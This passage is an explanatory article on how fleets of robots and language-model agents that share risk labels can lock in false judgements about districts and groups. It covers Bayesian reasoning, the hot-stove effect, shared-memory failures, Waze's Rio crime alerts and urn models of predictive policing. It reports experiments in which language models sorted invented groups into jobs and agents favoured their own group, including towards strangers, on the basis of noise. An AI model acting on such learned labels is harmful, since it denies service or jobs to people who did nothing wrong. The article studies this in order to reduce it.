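# Shared Risk Labels in Fleets of Learning Agents and Self-Reinforcing Profiling

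## What a shared risk label is and how a fleet of agents uses it

A risk label is a stored statement that a place, person or group is dangerous or likely to cause loss, kept without the full record it was based on. Examples include "high theft risk" on the map of a city district and "refuse orders from this customer". The label becomes shared when many separate decision-makers read it from the same file, map or database and adjust what they do. Police forces and insurers used shared risk labels long before computers did, and companies now run robots and software that keep common records of hazards.

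People who avoid or watch a place because of its label change what they later learn about it, which makes shared labels harder to correct than ordinary mistakes. These labels can go wrong in three ways. A label can be false. It can become true because people acted on it, as when shops leave a district with a bad reputation and the emptier streets become less safe. Or it can be accurate but unjust to act on, as when a courier turns away an honest customer because of what the neighbours did. Better evidence would correct a false label, but it wouldn't help the honest customer, because the label in that case is already accurate.

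Here, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Some agents are robots. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) defines robots as embodied systems able to carry out a complex series of actions autonomously. Other agents are programs in which a large language model (software trained on text to produce text) plans the steps of a task and operates other software. A fleet is a set of many agents that act separately but read and write beliefs in the same memory, map or database, called the shared store.

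### One label, step by step

For example, a company might have 20 delivery robots that serve two districts, A and B. Each visit to either district has a 2% chance of an incident, in which someone robs the robot, tips it over or damages it. The company does not know that the districts are equally safe and has to learn it from the robots' visits. A label might then arise as follows.

1. **Observation.** Robot 7 goes to district B on a Monday evening, and a passer-by kicks it over and takes the food. Its log holds the time, the street corner and a video, along with 40 earlier visits to B on which nothing happened.
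2. **Writing.** A program condenses the log into one line for the shared store: "District B: high theft risk."
3. **Retrieval.** On Tuesday the other 19 robots plan their routes, query the store about B and receive the line without the log.
4. **Action.** The planning software adds a penalty to any route through B, so the robots take fewer orders there, or none after dark.
5. **Writing back.** Robots in A go on adding observations of A. A robot that went round B may add "rerouted, B high risk", an entry that contains no new observation of B at all.

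By the fifth step the fleet is doing selective observation, which means it learns only about the places or people it has chosen to visit, check or deal with.

How much one theft should have changed the fleet's view of B depends on the base rate, which here is how common dangerous districts are in general. Suppose that, across many cities, one district in ten is dangerous, with incidents on 10% of visits, and the other nine are ordinary, with incidents on 2%. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds that a district is dangerous by how many times more likely the observation is in a dangerous district than in an ordinary one. The odds start at 1 to 9. A theft is five times as likely in a dangerous district, so after a single visit that ends in a theft the odds are 5 to 9. B then has about a 36% chance of being dangerous, so it is still more likely to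 be ordinary.

Each quiet visit lowers the odds that B is dangerous, but only slightly, because most visits are quiet in both kinds of district. The probability of a quiet visit is 0.90 in a dangerous district and 0.98 in the other kind, so each one multiplies the odds by about 0.92. It takes 19 quiet visits to cancel one theft. Robot 7 had already made 40, and on its full record the probability that B is dangerous is under 2%. A robot that reads only "high theft risk" cannot tell whether the evidence supports a probability of 36%, 2% or something near certainty.

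The districts' incident counts can also differ by chance alone. After 100 visits to each, the company should expect two incidents in A and two in B, but each district has a 14% chance of four or more. The counts will differ about four times in five, so a company that labels whichever district looks worse will usually label one of them.

The counts also depend on how the company learns of an incident. A discovered incident is recorded because an agent or officer was sent there, while a reported incident is recorded because someone else reported it, wherever the agents were. Suppose A and B are equally dangerous, and a visit to either has a 2% chance of discovering an incident. If the robots make 300 visits to A and 100 to B, they can expect to discover six incidents in A and two in B. Residents' telephone calls don't depend on the number of robot visits in this way, although they have other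 distortions.

### Places, individuals and groups

A label on an individual is based on what that person did or reportedly did, and an error affects one person, who may be able to contest it. A label on a place covers everyone who lives, works or trades there, even though a theft that is fair evidence about the thief is poor evidence about 10,000 neighbours. A label on a group extends further, to people no agent in the fleet has ever met.

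Where people live apart by race or income, a place label works as a group label even if nobody mentions a group. Suppose a fleet cuts its service to B by a fraction *c*, and a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of another live in B. The first group loses *pc* of its service on average and the second loses *qc*, a gap of *c*(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. If the fleet halves its visits, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in B, the losses are 40% and 10%. Leaving race out of the software does not help, because addresses still indicate race. Londoño and colleagues make the same point about robots that learn from data in which protected attributes never appear explicitly.

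Route planning can produce such a gap without a risk label. In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão (2020) simulated a drone searching for disaster victims in Oxford. The drone left a base in the centre, used census data to seek out densely populated streets and had to return to recharge. Its designer's only aim was to find as many people as possible. But students are concentrated in the centre of Oxford, while older residents and ethnic minorities are more concentrated elsewhere, so a person's chance of being found was strongly correlated with age and ethnicity. Older people, whom rescuers often try to reach first, were less likely to be found.

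Routes that found the age groups in truer proportion existed, but they found fewer people in total because older residents live further out and more scattered. Some fairness rules also backfired. Requiring equal numbers of men and women, for example, could leave both sexes worse off than a rule that followed their shares of the population. The study simulated one trip in one city, and the drone did not learn during the flight. Civic and Responsible AI's publication list *Robots, safety, and bias* includes a 2021 paper in which Brandão found that standard algorithms for covering a whole area, especially those that minimise average waiting time, also have biases that follow the segregation of social groups.

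A fleet can also acquire group labels that aren't based on any observation. In a 2025 paper, Hundt and colleagues tested language models proposed for controlling robots. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people.

### Shared memory for software agents

Most language-model agents used to begin each task with an empty memory. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents whose behaviour depends on preferences, permissions, lessons and summaries kept from earlier work. They warn that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because the software retrieves it more readily. Across the 435 works they coded, researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving these records than to governing, repairing or discarding them.

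When many agents share one memory, engineers face what Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, call the fleet-memory problem. They define a fleet-memory system by five components: the agents, the shared memory, the rules of access, the provenance of each entry (the record of which original observation a stored claim comes from) and an ordering in time that settles which entry replaces which. Every write carries a writer, a content, a scope of permitted readers, a time and a provenance. Ordinary memory software returns whatever text most resembles the query. A governed store also checks who is asking, whether the entry is current and where it came from. Margalit and colleagues name four ways for this to fail, and each has a counterpart among the delivery robots:

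- **Unauthorized leakage:** an agent retrieves an entry outside its permitted scope, such as a note about a customer that was meant for the billing staff.
- **Stale propagation:** an update does not reach every agent. The company withdraws the label on B, and half the robots go on avoiding the district.
- **Contradiction persistence:** "B is safe" and "B is dangerous" both stay in the store, and a robot that reads both has no principled way to choose.
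- **Provenance collapse:** nobody can trace the line about B back to Robot 7 and its Monday evening.

The same team tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that it builds itself, and did not compare it with a rival. Using the service's provenance records, the team rebuilt all 50 of its four-step chains of entries with the right writer at each step. In a lightly loaded test of eight facts, the first search after each write returned the new entry, with a median delay of 0.83 seconds. A label written by one agent can therefore reach its whole fleet before a second agent has looked at the district.

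Corrections worked less well. When the service accepted two conflicting entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a duplicate filter ran first and rejected 206 of 400 writes before they reached the contradiction check. Some of those rejections occurred because the test sentences were repetitive. The rest point to a real flaw, since contradictory statements often differ by a single word. The filter could treat "District B is safe" as a duplicate of "District B is dangerous" and reject the entry that would have corrected B's label.

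All four are failures in how entries are handled. Robot 7's entry could have a known author, an up-to-date timestamp, the right readers and no conflicting entry in the store, and still be wrong about B, so even a well-run shared memory can spread false claims.

### Hazard maps and crime warnings in use

Vehicle fleets routinely share observations. Waymo (2020) explained that when one of its driverless cars detects a changed road, the car reroutes and passes the information to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announced a pilot that sends the cars' pothole detections to city and state officials, alongside reports from users of the navigation app Waze. According to HOT 105's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, Robot.com's delivery robots collected about 35,000 data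 points on pavements in a year, with a severity rating for each problem. Roads & Bridges' *Your Burrito Robot Might Be Mapping the Future of City Sidewalks* reported that officials in West Hollywood are considering whether such data could identify places where pedestrians face higher risks. These labels describe the physical condition of roads and pavements, which the next machine to pass can check.

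A fleet may also avoid an area because of danger from people. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, vandals damaged or burned at least six Waymo cars in Los Angeles. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, quoted the company's statement that it had removed its vehicles from downtown and would not serve that area "at the moment". 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) added that Waymo had temporarily disabled the cars' ability to drive there. People made this decision for good reasons, and it applied to every car in the fleet at once, for a short time. Companies don't always avoid areas where vandalism occurs. Avride told reporters that a few cases in Philadelphia had not changed its plans to expand there, according to Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets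 in Dallas*.

The best-documented crime labels for drivers are in Rio de Janeiro. In October 2015 a couple followed Waze's directions into a favela, a poor informal settlement, where gunfire killed the wife, Regina Múrmura. In August 2016 Waze began warning drivers about 25 areas of the city, a step it said it had been considering before her death. Quartz's *Waze can now warn you about high-crime neighborhoods in cities* (2016) listed the sources as an anonymous crime hotline, volunteer map editors and the company's Brazilian staff. The hotline's reports are skewed. Nick Barnes, a political scientist who works with the data, said in MacSurfer's *Crime Alerts Come to Brazilian Waze, Just in Time for the Olympics* that they mostly reflect crime in favelas, where residents may fear going on record with the police.

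Waze then removed from its list the areas where its users often drove, reasoning that they were comfortable with the risk. This rule takes the label off busy districts, whatever their crime rate, and keeps it on places that users seldom enter. According to its help page, Waze now offers these alerts only in Israel and limited parts of Rio, and it routes drivers around high-risk areas by default. If the old rule still applied, this default would reduce the traffic that could get an area off the list.

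Waze said it had not considered the racial makeup of the areas, and it tried to limit the stigma by publishing neither their names nor a map. With no public list to check, residents of Rocinha, Rio's largest favela, protested against a label that Waze said Rocinha did not have. A driver may have seen an alert while passing nearby. Some of Waze's labels covered a whole neighbourhood, whereas CrimeRadar, a rival app built on 14 million crime records, divided the city into blocks of 250 by 250 metres. Its makers found 80% of violent crime in less than 5% of the blocks. On those figures, a label on an entire neighbourhood will cover many streets with little violence. In STVP's *Navigating Safety Solutions* (2024), Di-Ann Eisnor of Waze acknowledged that people often lump Rio's dangerous neighbourhoods together, and said that the app must still serve those who live there.

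The danger is real. eNCA's *In Rio de Janeiro, a wrong turn leads from paradise to peril* cites the monitoring group Fogo Cruzado, which counted 19 people hit by gunfire in 2024, five fatally, after civilians or police officers entered favelas by mistake. Uber told the same reporters that it may block trip requests from some areas at certain times. A warning can save the life of a tourist about to take a wrong turn, but blocking requests also strands residents who know the streets and want a ride home.

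Brazilian legislators have considered making such labels compulsory. Senator Wilder Morais's *Projeto de Lei n° 1169, de 2025* (Morais, 2025) would have required navigation apps to avoid planning routes into areas that police statistics mark as high-risk, unless the user turned this default setting off. Every navigation company in the country would have drawn its labels from one source, the police. A Senate committee replaced Morais's text with a substitute, which went to the Chamber of Deputies in November 2025 (Senado Federal, 2025).

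### Which steps anyone has observed

Deployed systems already perform the first three steps of the loop. Cars and delivery robots observe and record hazards, and other machines and officials read the records. The fourth step, avoidance across a whole fleet, happened in downtown Los Angeles on human orders and happens in Waze's routing by default. There is little documentation of fleets that write their own crime labels and act on them without human involvement. The delivery companies have publicly discussed kerb ramps, crossings and vandalism, but their routing software could still contain crime labels. Evidence that language-model agents act on false claims from a shared memory comes from experiments.

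The fifth step, in which the fleet's own choices reduce or distort the evidence until a wrong label can no longer be corrected, is an inference in the case of robots. It is based on mathematical models and on studies of predictive policing, in which software used past crime records to choose where officers went. The analogy needs care because police go to the district marked as dangerous and discover more incidents there, while delivery robots avoid it and so discover none.

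## How avoiding a place or group keeps a false label alive

A fleet that avoids district B records no quiet visits there, so it never collects the evidence that could show B's risk label is false. A false label will still be there a year later, and nobody who reads the shared store will notice the error. This is lock-in, in which a belief that came from early chance or old records persists because no new evidence comes in to change it.

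### The hot-stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called a bias of this kind the "hot-stove effect". They argued that learning itself can make people and organisations seem averse to risk and change, because learners repeat what has worked and drop what has not. The usual explanations for this common pattern were temperament and culture.

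The bias arises because a learner who pursues whatever looks good and avoids whatever looks bad will correct overestimates but not underestimates, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it eats elsewhere and never finds out.

Suppose that many delivery robots each make five trial visits to B, where the true incident rate is 2%. Each robot keeps its own log and returns to B only if all five visits passed without an incident. About 90.4% of the robots have no incident and record a rate of zero. They keep visiting, so their recorded rates gradually rise to 2%. The other 9.6% record a rate of at least 20% and never go back. Straight after the five visits, the average recorded rate across all the robots is exactly 2%. In the long run it rises to 3.8%, nearly double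 the true rate, because the robots that return correct their low estimates while the high estimates stay fixed, even though every robot counted its incidents correctly.

Partial avoidance can also keep a false label alive. Denrell extends the argument to learners who take a smaller sample of whatever they think inferior. In the previous section's example, 19 quiet visits were enough to offset one theft. A fleet that visits B 20 times a week makes those visits within a week. If the label cuts that to one visit a week, they take 19 weeks.

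Denrell applied the idea to people's impressions of one another in a 2005 article, *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*. People usually seek out those they liked at first, so a bad first impression reduces the contact that might change it, and bad impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change when people go on meeting for other reasons, as two clerks at neighbouring desks do. Denrell has since offered the mechanism as one explanation of discrimination and of favouritism towards one's own group.

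### What a bare label leaves out

Suppose that the robots, which have so far learned alone, now share labels, and that one incident is enough for a robot to write "high theft risk". A robot that makes five visits to B has a 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% chance of labelling it. If 20 robots make five visits each and all of them adopt any label that one of them writes, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 86.7%. The chance rises because the fleet makes 20 times as many visits, although B is as safe as before and no robot has become more careless. The fleet also has no rule for removing the label.

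A label produced this way is very weak evidence that a district is dangerous. A dangerous district, with incidents on 10% of visits, would almost certainly get the label from 100 visits, but an ordinary one would also get it 86.7% of the time. If one district in ten is dangerous, learning that the fleet has labelled B raises the probability that B is dangerous from 10% to about 11%. The same label from one robot working alone would raise it to 32%, so the label becomes weaker evidence as more robots are able to write it.

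The label omits the number of visits the robots made. If each robot instead recorded its counts, such as "5 visits, 0 incidents" or "5 visits, 1 incident", and the software added them up, the expected total would be two incidents in 100 visits, which is the right rate. By the same Bayesian calculation as before, exactly two incidents in 100 visits would put the probability that B is dangerous below 0.1%. The company could then label a district only if it had five or more incidents in 100 visits. This rule would wrongly label an ordinary district about 5% of the time and correctly label a dangerous one about 98% of the time. Pooling therefore makes the fleet more accurate when the robots share counts, but much less accurate when they share only labels.

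The hot-stove effect persists even when the fleet keeps accurate counts. Suppose the fleet records every visit to B but leaves for good after the first incident. The recorded rate is then one divided by the number of visits, whether the incident comes on the third visit or the hundredth. On average this rate is 8%, four times the true figure, because the fleet always stops counting right after an incident. The tally at least lets a reader see when a rate is based on only three visits, and so is weak evidence, which a bare label hides.

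### How good luck with one group harms the others

In the hot-stove effect, a bad experience starts the avoidance. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, showed that a good experience with someone else can also start it. They modelled a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses a partner from one of four groups and wants as much help as possible. Members of every group help 90% of the time, but the decision-maker doesn't know this and learns only from the partners chosen.

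In the model, the belief about each group is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and both start at 1, so every rate is equally likely at first. Each success adds one to *a*, each failure adds one to *b*, and the expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The decision-maker uses Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one random rate from each group's curve and picks the group with the highest draw. It picks groups with good records most often, but still sometimes picks groups with little record. Those occasional picks are exploration, meaning choices made partly to learn.

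Each group starts with a 25% chance of selection. If the first partner helps, the expected rate for that partner's group rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and its chance of selection in the next round rises to 40%. After *s* successes in a row with that group, and with the others untried, its chance is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 4), which is 50% after two successes and 75% after eight. The expected rate for the three untried groups stays at 0.50, far below their true 0.90, although nobody in them has done anything wrong. If the first partner fails to help, that group's chance of selection falls to 10%.

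Bai, Fiske and Griffiths ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds. The simulated decision-makers settled mainly on one group, determined by early luck, and rated it above the rest. Decision-makers who met partners at random had equal contact with all four groups and estimated them more accurately. When the researchers set the success rates at 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most groups well.

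The same researchers then tested 2,404 people in an online game set in the fictional Toma City. Players chose business partners from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and earned a cent whenever a partner helped. The first experiment, with 399 people, mainly compared players who chose their own partners with players whose partners the program assigned at random. All four groups helped 90% of the time. Players who chose met their favourite group 22 times on average and the others 10, seven and five times. Afterwards they estimated that the groups would help 86, 67, 57 and 42 times in 100, while players with random partners estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76. Because the researchers ranked the groups separately for each person before averaging, some spread would appear even among unbiased players, so the relevant result is the difference between the two conditions.

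The second experiment, with 2,005 people, found a smaller effect. Choosers and non-choosers differed by 0.43 standard deviations in how unequal they thought the groups were, down from 1.14 in the first experiment. In one condition, which resembles a shared store, participants made no choices and instead watched an earlier player's choices and outcomes in their original order. Their estimates (89, 75, 65 and 54) were slightly more unequal than those of people who had chosen for themselves. A one-sided record can therefore bias someone who had no part in making it, even when the record includes every success and failure.

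### Language models in the hiring game

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), turned Toma City into a hiring game. The player recommends people for 20 kinds of job, which fall into four classes by how much competence and warmth people associate with them. People associate doctors with both, lawyers with competence but not warmth, childcare aides with warmth but not competence, and janitors with neither. Each round has one vacancy and one applicant from each group. Although every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, players sorted the groups into different kinds of work and then judged the groups' characters by the jobs they had given them.

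Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play this game. In each round, the model saw the vacancy, named a group and learned whether the hire had succeeded. It could also see all the earlier rounds of that game. Each game lasted 40 rounds, and every model played 30 games under each style of prompt.

The team measured sorting with a stratification index. For a group that receives a share *p*ⱼ of its hires in job class *j*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ, which is 2 when the hires fall evenly across the four classes and 0 when they all fall into one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over games. It ranges from 0, when every group is spread evenly across the job classes, to 2, when each group works in only one.

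Random hiring scored 0.25 rather than 0 because a group gets only about ten hires in a game, and these rarely divide evenly among the four classes of job. People scored 0.84, and the leading models in the study averaged 1.39. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned in writing before each choice. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 without written reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. If each group has one main class of job and its other hires fall evenly across the remaining three, the human score corresponds to about 77% of a group's hires in its main class, the models' average to about 90%, and o3's score to about 98%.

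Wu and colleagues ran two checks on whether the models learned these patterns during the game or already associated some of the invented names with jobs such as doctor. They first measured how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next. These jobs changed about as much for the models as for people, which suggests that most of the sorting grew out of each game's early luck. In the second check, models filled single vacancies with no history, and the index over 400 hires at a time ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. The team compared this with 0.25, the random score for games of 40 hires, but 400 random hires spread evenly among the groups would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning had the highest score in this check and the most repetitive pattern across games, so some of its very high index in the games may reflect preferences it had before they began. The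 evidence for learned sorting is better for o3, whose patterns varied between games about as much as people's did.

Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones in all six families tested. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when neither reasoned in writing. The models that sorted most also tended to do better on BBQ, a standard test for familiar social stereotypes in answers to single questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw firmer conclusions from past outcomes, which helps with most tasks but does harm when the outcomes are noise. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

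### Which changes reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues then varied the prompts, the setting and the goal.

| Change | Effect on the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning before each choice | Small falls for most models, often not statistically significant |
| More randomness in the model's output | No significant fall in three of four models; Qwen 2.5 72B fell to 0.91 |
| Refugee resettlement or military postings instead of hiring, with no points | Still high, averaging 1.13 and 1.26 |
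| Success rate of 10% instead of 90% | Falls of very different sizes; only two combinations of model and prompt scored below random hiring |
| Realistic success rates of 6% to 87%, depending on the job (GPT-4o only) | 0.82, or 0.60 with written reasoning |
| Age and education of each refugee | Average fall of 0.70 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape of each refugee | Average fall of 0.42 |
| Requests to be fair, or statements that the model or the city values equality or diversity | Partial and inconsistent falls |
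| A bonus for variety in hiring | Below random hiring for almost every model; Gemini 2.5 Flash remained biased |

The result for low success rates fits the beta model. When most hires fail, no group builds up an early lead and a player has reason to keep trying other groups. Personal details helped because the models could attribute an outcome to something other than ethnicity. But even irrelevant details had some effect, so part of the improvement may come simply from a more varied prompt.

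The bonus for variety worked best. It added 1/(1 + *n*) points for each hire, where *n* is the number of people from the same group already hired for that class of job. A group's first hire for a class of job therefore earned one extra point, and its second earned half a point. A successful hire also earned one point, so at first the bonus was worth as much as success, and a model maximising its total had good reason to rotate the groups, however it rated them. The even hiring shows that models pursue a measurable goal, but it doesn't show that they came to rate the groups as equal. Where groups really do differ in their suitability for particular jobs, the bonus penalises good matches. In a separate test with such differences built in, Wu and colleagues found that the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

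In another test, each group had one job class in which it succeeded 90% of the time and others in which it succeeded 85%, 80% or 75% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the best group for a job 26.3% of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2% after 80, when guessing would give 25%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot adapt their exploration to a longer game. But the task is also very hard. There are 16 combinations of group and job class, so even if hiring were spread equally, 40 rounds would give only two or three observations of each, far too few to tell 90% from 75% reliably. An ideal player would also often be wrong, but it could report that it didn't know.

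These experiments show that a language model can infer a false difference between groups from a few dozen outcomes. Each model played alone and read its own record, so the experiments did not test a shared memory. If a model wrote its conclusion into a memory that other agents read, those agents would start with a difference that no longer looked like noise.

### From known members to strangers

In October 2026, Chen tested whether agents apply what they have learned about a group to members they have never dealt with (*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, 2026). The experiment adapted the minimal-group method from social psychology, in which researchers assign people to groups with meaningless names and see whether they favour their own. Chen split eight agents, all running the same model, into two groups with names such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between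 one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received. It then made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself.

The group name alone had a modest effect on these decisions. When agents could keep nothing, as in earlier studies of this kind, the models that responded to the names gave their own group a median of about six more points out of ten than the other group. The gap shrank to about two when agents lost every point they gave away. The ten rounds of history had a larger effect, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. On 13 of the 15, the effect extended to strangers, who appeared in the log in a single line with their group and a note that they had not yet dealt with anyone. On GPT-4.1 mini, history added about 3.5 points of favouritism towards a stranger from the agent's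 own group over one from the other.

Chen also wrote artificial histories to find out what the agents had learned. Favouritism almost disappeared when the groups in the history treated each other equally, and it reversed when the agent's own group favoured the other side. The agents were copying the behaviour they had observed and using the label to decide whom to apply it to. An individual's record could override the label in 11 models, which favoured a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, but the four smallest models still went by the group.

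This mechanism differs from the hot-stove effect. Chen's agents could not avoid anyone in the ten rounds, so their evidence was not one-sided, and they were learning how to treat groups rather than how risky the groups were. The study is relevant to fleets because it shows how agents apply a lesson learned from a few known members to everyone with the same label. It also suggests that a fleet does better when it stores what individuals did instead of a verdict on their group, at least if the model is strong enough to use such a record.

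The newest models in the study behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after a real history, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also showed almost no effect of history. This doesn't overturn the trend that Wu and colleagues found, because an even split is an obvious answer when dividing points, but in hiring a vacancy goes to one person. GPT-6 Astra also responded strongly to an artificial history in which the groups were hostile to each other. A plainer version of the prompt removed the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

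### When it is reasonable to stop looking

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths designed their model to show that a false label can persist without bad reasoning. Thompson sampling has mathematical guarantees of good performance. In Toma City, a player can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds whichever partners they choose, because every group is equally helpful. A player who deals only with the Tufa therefore loses nothing by never learning the truth about the Weki. On this view, any fault lies in the situation, because the learner needed only a good partner and had no reason to keep looking after finding one.

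The argument justifies a choice of partner, but not the belief that the other groups are worse. A company can sensibly keep its robots in district A and record B as "unknown, few visits", but it has no good reason to record B as dangerous. This matters because other people and programs may use the record for decisions with higher stakes than a dinner delivery.

The argument is also weaker for a fleet than for one robot, because a fleet can use what it learns many more times. Suppose a single visit to B has ended in a theft, and the chance that B is dangerous is 36%. Forty more visits would lead to an average of 0.8 incidents if B is ordinary and four if it is dangerous. The expected result of testing B is therefore a little over one more incident than if the same robots went to an ordinary district. That isn't worth it for a robot with five deliveries left, but it could be well worth it for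 a company that might otherwise avoid a whole district for years. If the danger is gunfire and the traveller is a person, one extra incident is too many, and the company would need evidence that doesn't require a visit.

None of this accounts for the losses of the people avoided. In their later paper, Bai and colleagues describe the sorting as adaptive for the decision-maker and harmful to the collective. A Weki applicant whom nobody hires cannot show how well she would have done the job, and her lost wages don't appear in the employer's score. The same is true of the restaurant in B that no robot visits.

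When decision-makers learn separately, their errors don't all fall on the same group, which gives each group some protection. In the simulations by Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, chance decided which group each player favoured. They note that their work therefore explains the stereotypes of individuals rather than those a whole society holds. If 20 robots each learn alone from five visits, about two will wrongly avoid B and the other 18 will keep delivering there. If the robots share bare labels, there is an 86.7% chance that none of them will keep delivering to B.

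## How visits guided by past records turn small differences into large ones

Unlike delivery robots, police patrols, security guards and fraud investigators go to districts with bad labels, so they collect plenty of evidence about them. But a program that counts incidents without counting visits will rate heavily patrolled districts as dangerous.

### Balls, draws and new balls

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn, an imaginary container of coloured balls used to study how past outcomes change the odds of later ones. In the model, one police officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each in B. Every day goes as follows.

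1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. The chance of visiting A is therefore A's share of the records.
2. During the visit the officer discovers an incident with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
3. If there is an incident, the officer adds one more ball of the same colour. If not, the urn stays as it was.

The share of red balls is the department's estimate of how much of the crime happens in A, and it also determines how often the officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues made the other conditions favourable by assuming that officers discover incidents at the true rate and that nobody falsifies a record. At first the urn contains only discovered incidents.

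### Equal areas: lock-in

Suppose that the two areas are equally dangerous. If a share *x* of the *N* balls is red, the next new ball is red with probability *x*, and the expected share after it is

[*x*(*Nx* + 1) + (1 − *x*)*Nx*] / (*N* + 1) = *x*.

On average, then, the share stays the same, whatever its current value, so nothing pulls it towards the correct value of one half. Each new ball changes the share less than the one before, because the urn is fuller, so the share eventually settles at a value determined by chance.

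With one ball of each colour at the start, the first two new balls are both red with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. They are both black with the same probability, so the chance of one of each is also 1/3, compared with 1/2 for heads and tails in two tosses of a fair coin. More generally, after *n* new balls, every number of red ones from 0 to *n* is equally likely. The long-run share of visits to A can therefore end anywhere from 0 to 1, with no value more likely than another.

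For other starting records, the long-run share is drawn at random from a beta distribution, the family of curves that described beliefs in the Toma City model. With *a* red and *b* black balls at the start, its density is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1)(1 − *x*)^(*b*−1) and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, writes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this random limit and that economists call it lock-in.

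Suppose a patrol fleet starts with the records from the first section's example, six for A and two for B. A's long-run share of visits averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and A has a 94% chance of ending with more than half. A longer history with the same ratio makes the error more likely to persist. With 600 records for A and 200 for B, the average is still 75%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points.

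This kind of lock-in can happen even if officers visit B thousands of times and record every incident correctly. If three-quarters of the visits are to A, about three-quarters of the new records will come from A too, and they will seem to confirm the old ratio.

### Rates of 10% and 11%: runaway amplification

Now suppose that a visit to A discovers an incident 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Policing in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of visits to B. When B holds a share *y* of the balls, its share of the new ones is

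0.11*y* / [0.11*y* + 0.10(1 − *y*)],

which is larger than *y* for every value between 0 and 1. At half the balls, B receives 52.4% of the new ones. At 52.4% it receives 54.8%, and so on upwards. Using a general result from Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Polya urns via stochastic approximation*, Ensign and colleagues showed that B's share tends to 100% with certainty, provided that each area has at least one ball at the start. This is runaway amplification, in which a small difference in belief or in fact grows until nearly all attention goes to one side.

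The proof establishes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes to arrive, which can be extremely long. A theorem in Pemantle's survey implies that B's records grow as a power of A's, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two rates, here 1.1. If both areas start with 100 records, B has twice as many as A only once A has about 102,000. By the time B has nine times as many, A has about 350 billion. No police department will have that many records, and over any realistic period the old records and early luck matter more than the extra percentage point. With rates of 10% and 20%, the exponent is 2, and from the same start B has nine times as many records as A when A has just 900.

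Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with figures from Oakland, California, compiled by Lum and Isaac for an earlier simulation. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of actual drug use gave daily rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents, so a visit could add several balls. In proportion to these rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn instead moved towards sending every patrol there. The same happened when they paired the first area with a randomly chosen one that had seven old records and a daily rate of 2.36, although the first area's proportional share was then 61.0%.

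In these runs, every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate the limited period of data that crime-prediction software uses. This forgetting speeds up the runaway instead of correcting old errors, because it keeps the urn small, so each new ball counts for more. On the model's average path, the first of the two busiest areas receives more than 90% of visits within 1,000 days with forgetting, but only about 70% without it, although Ensign and colleagues report similar simulation results in both cases. When the areas are equal, forgetting also makes the locked-in split of visits unstable, because chance eventually removes the last ball of one colour and the officer never visits that area again.

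### What residents' reports add

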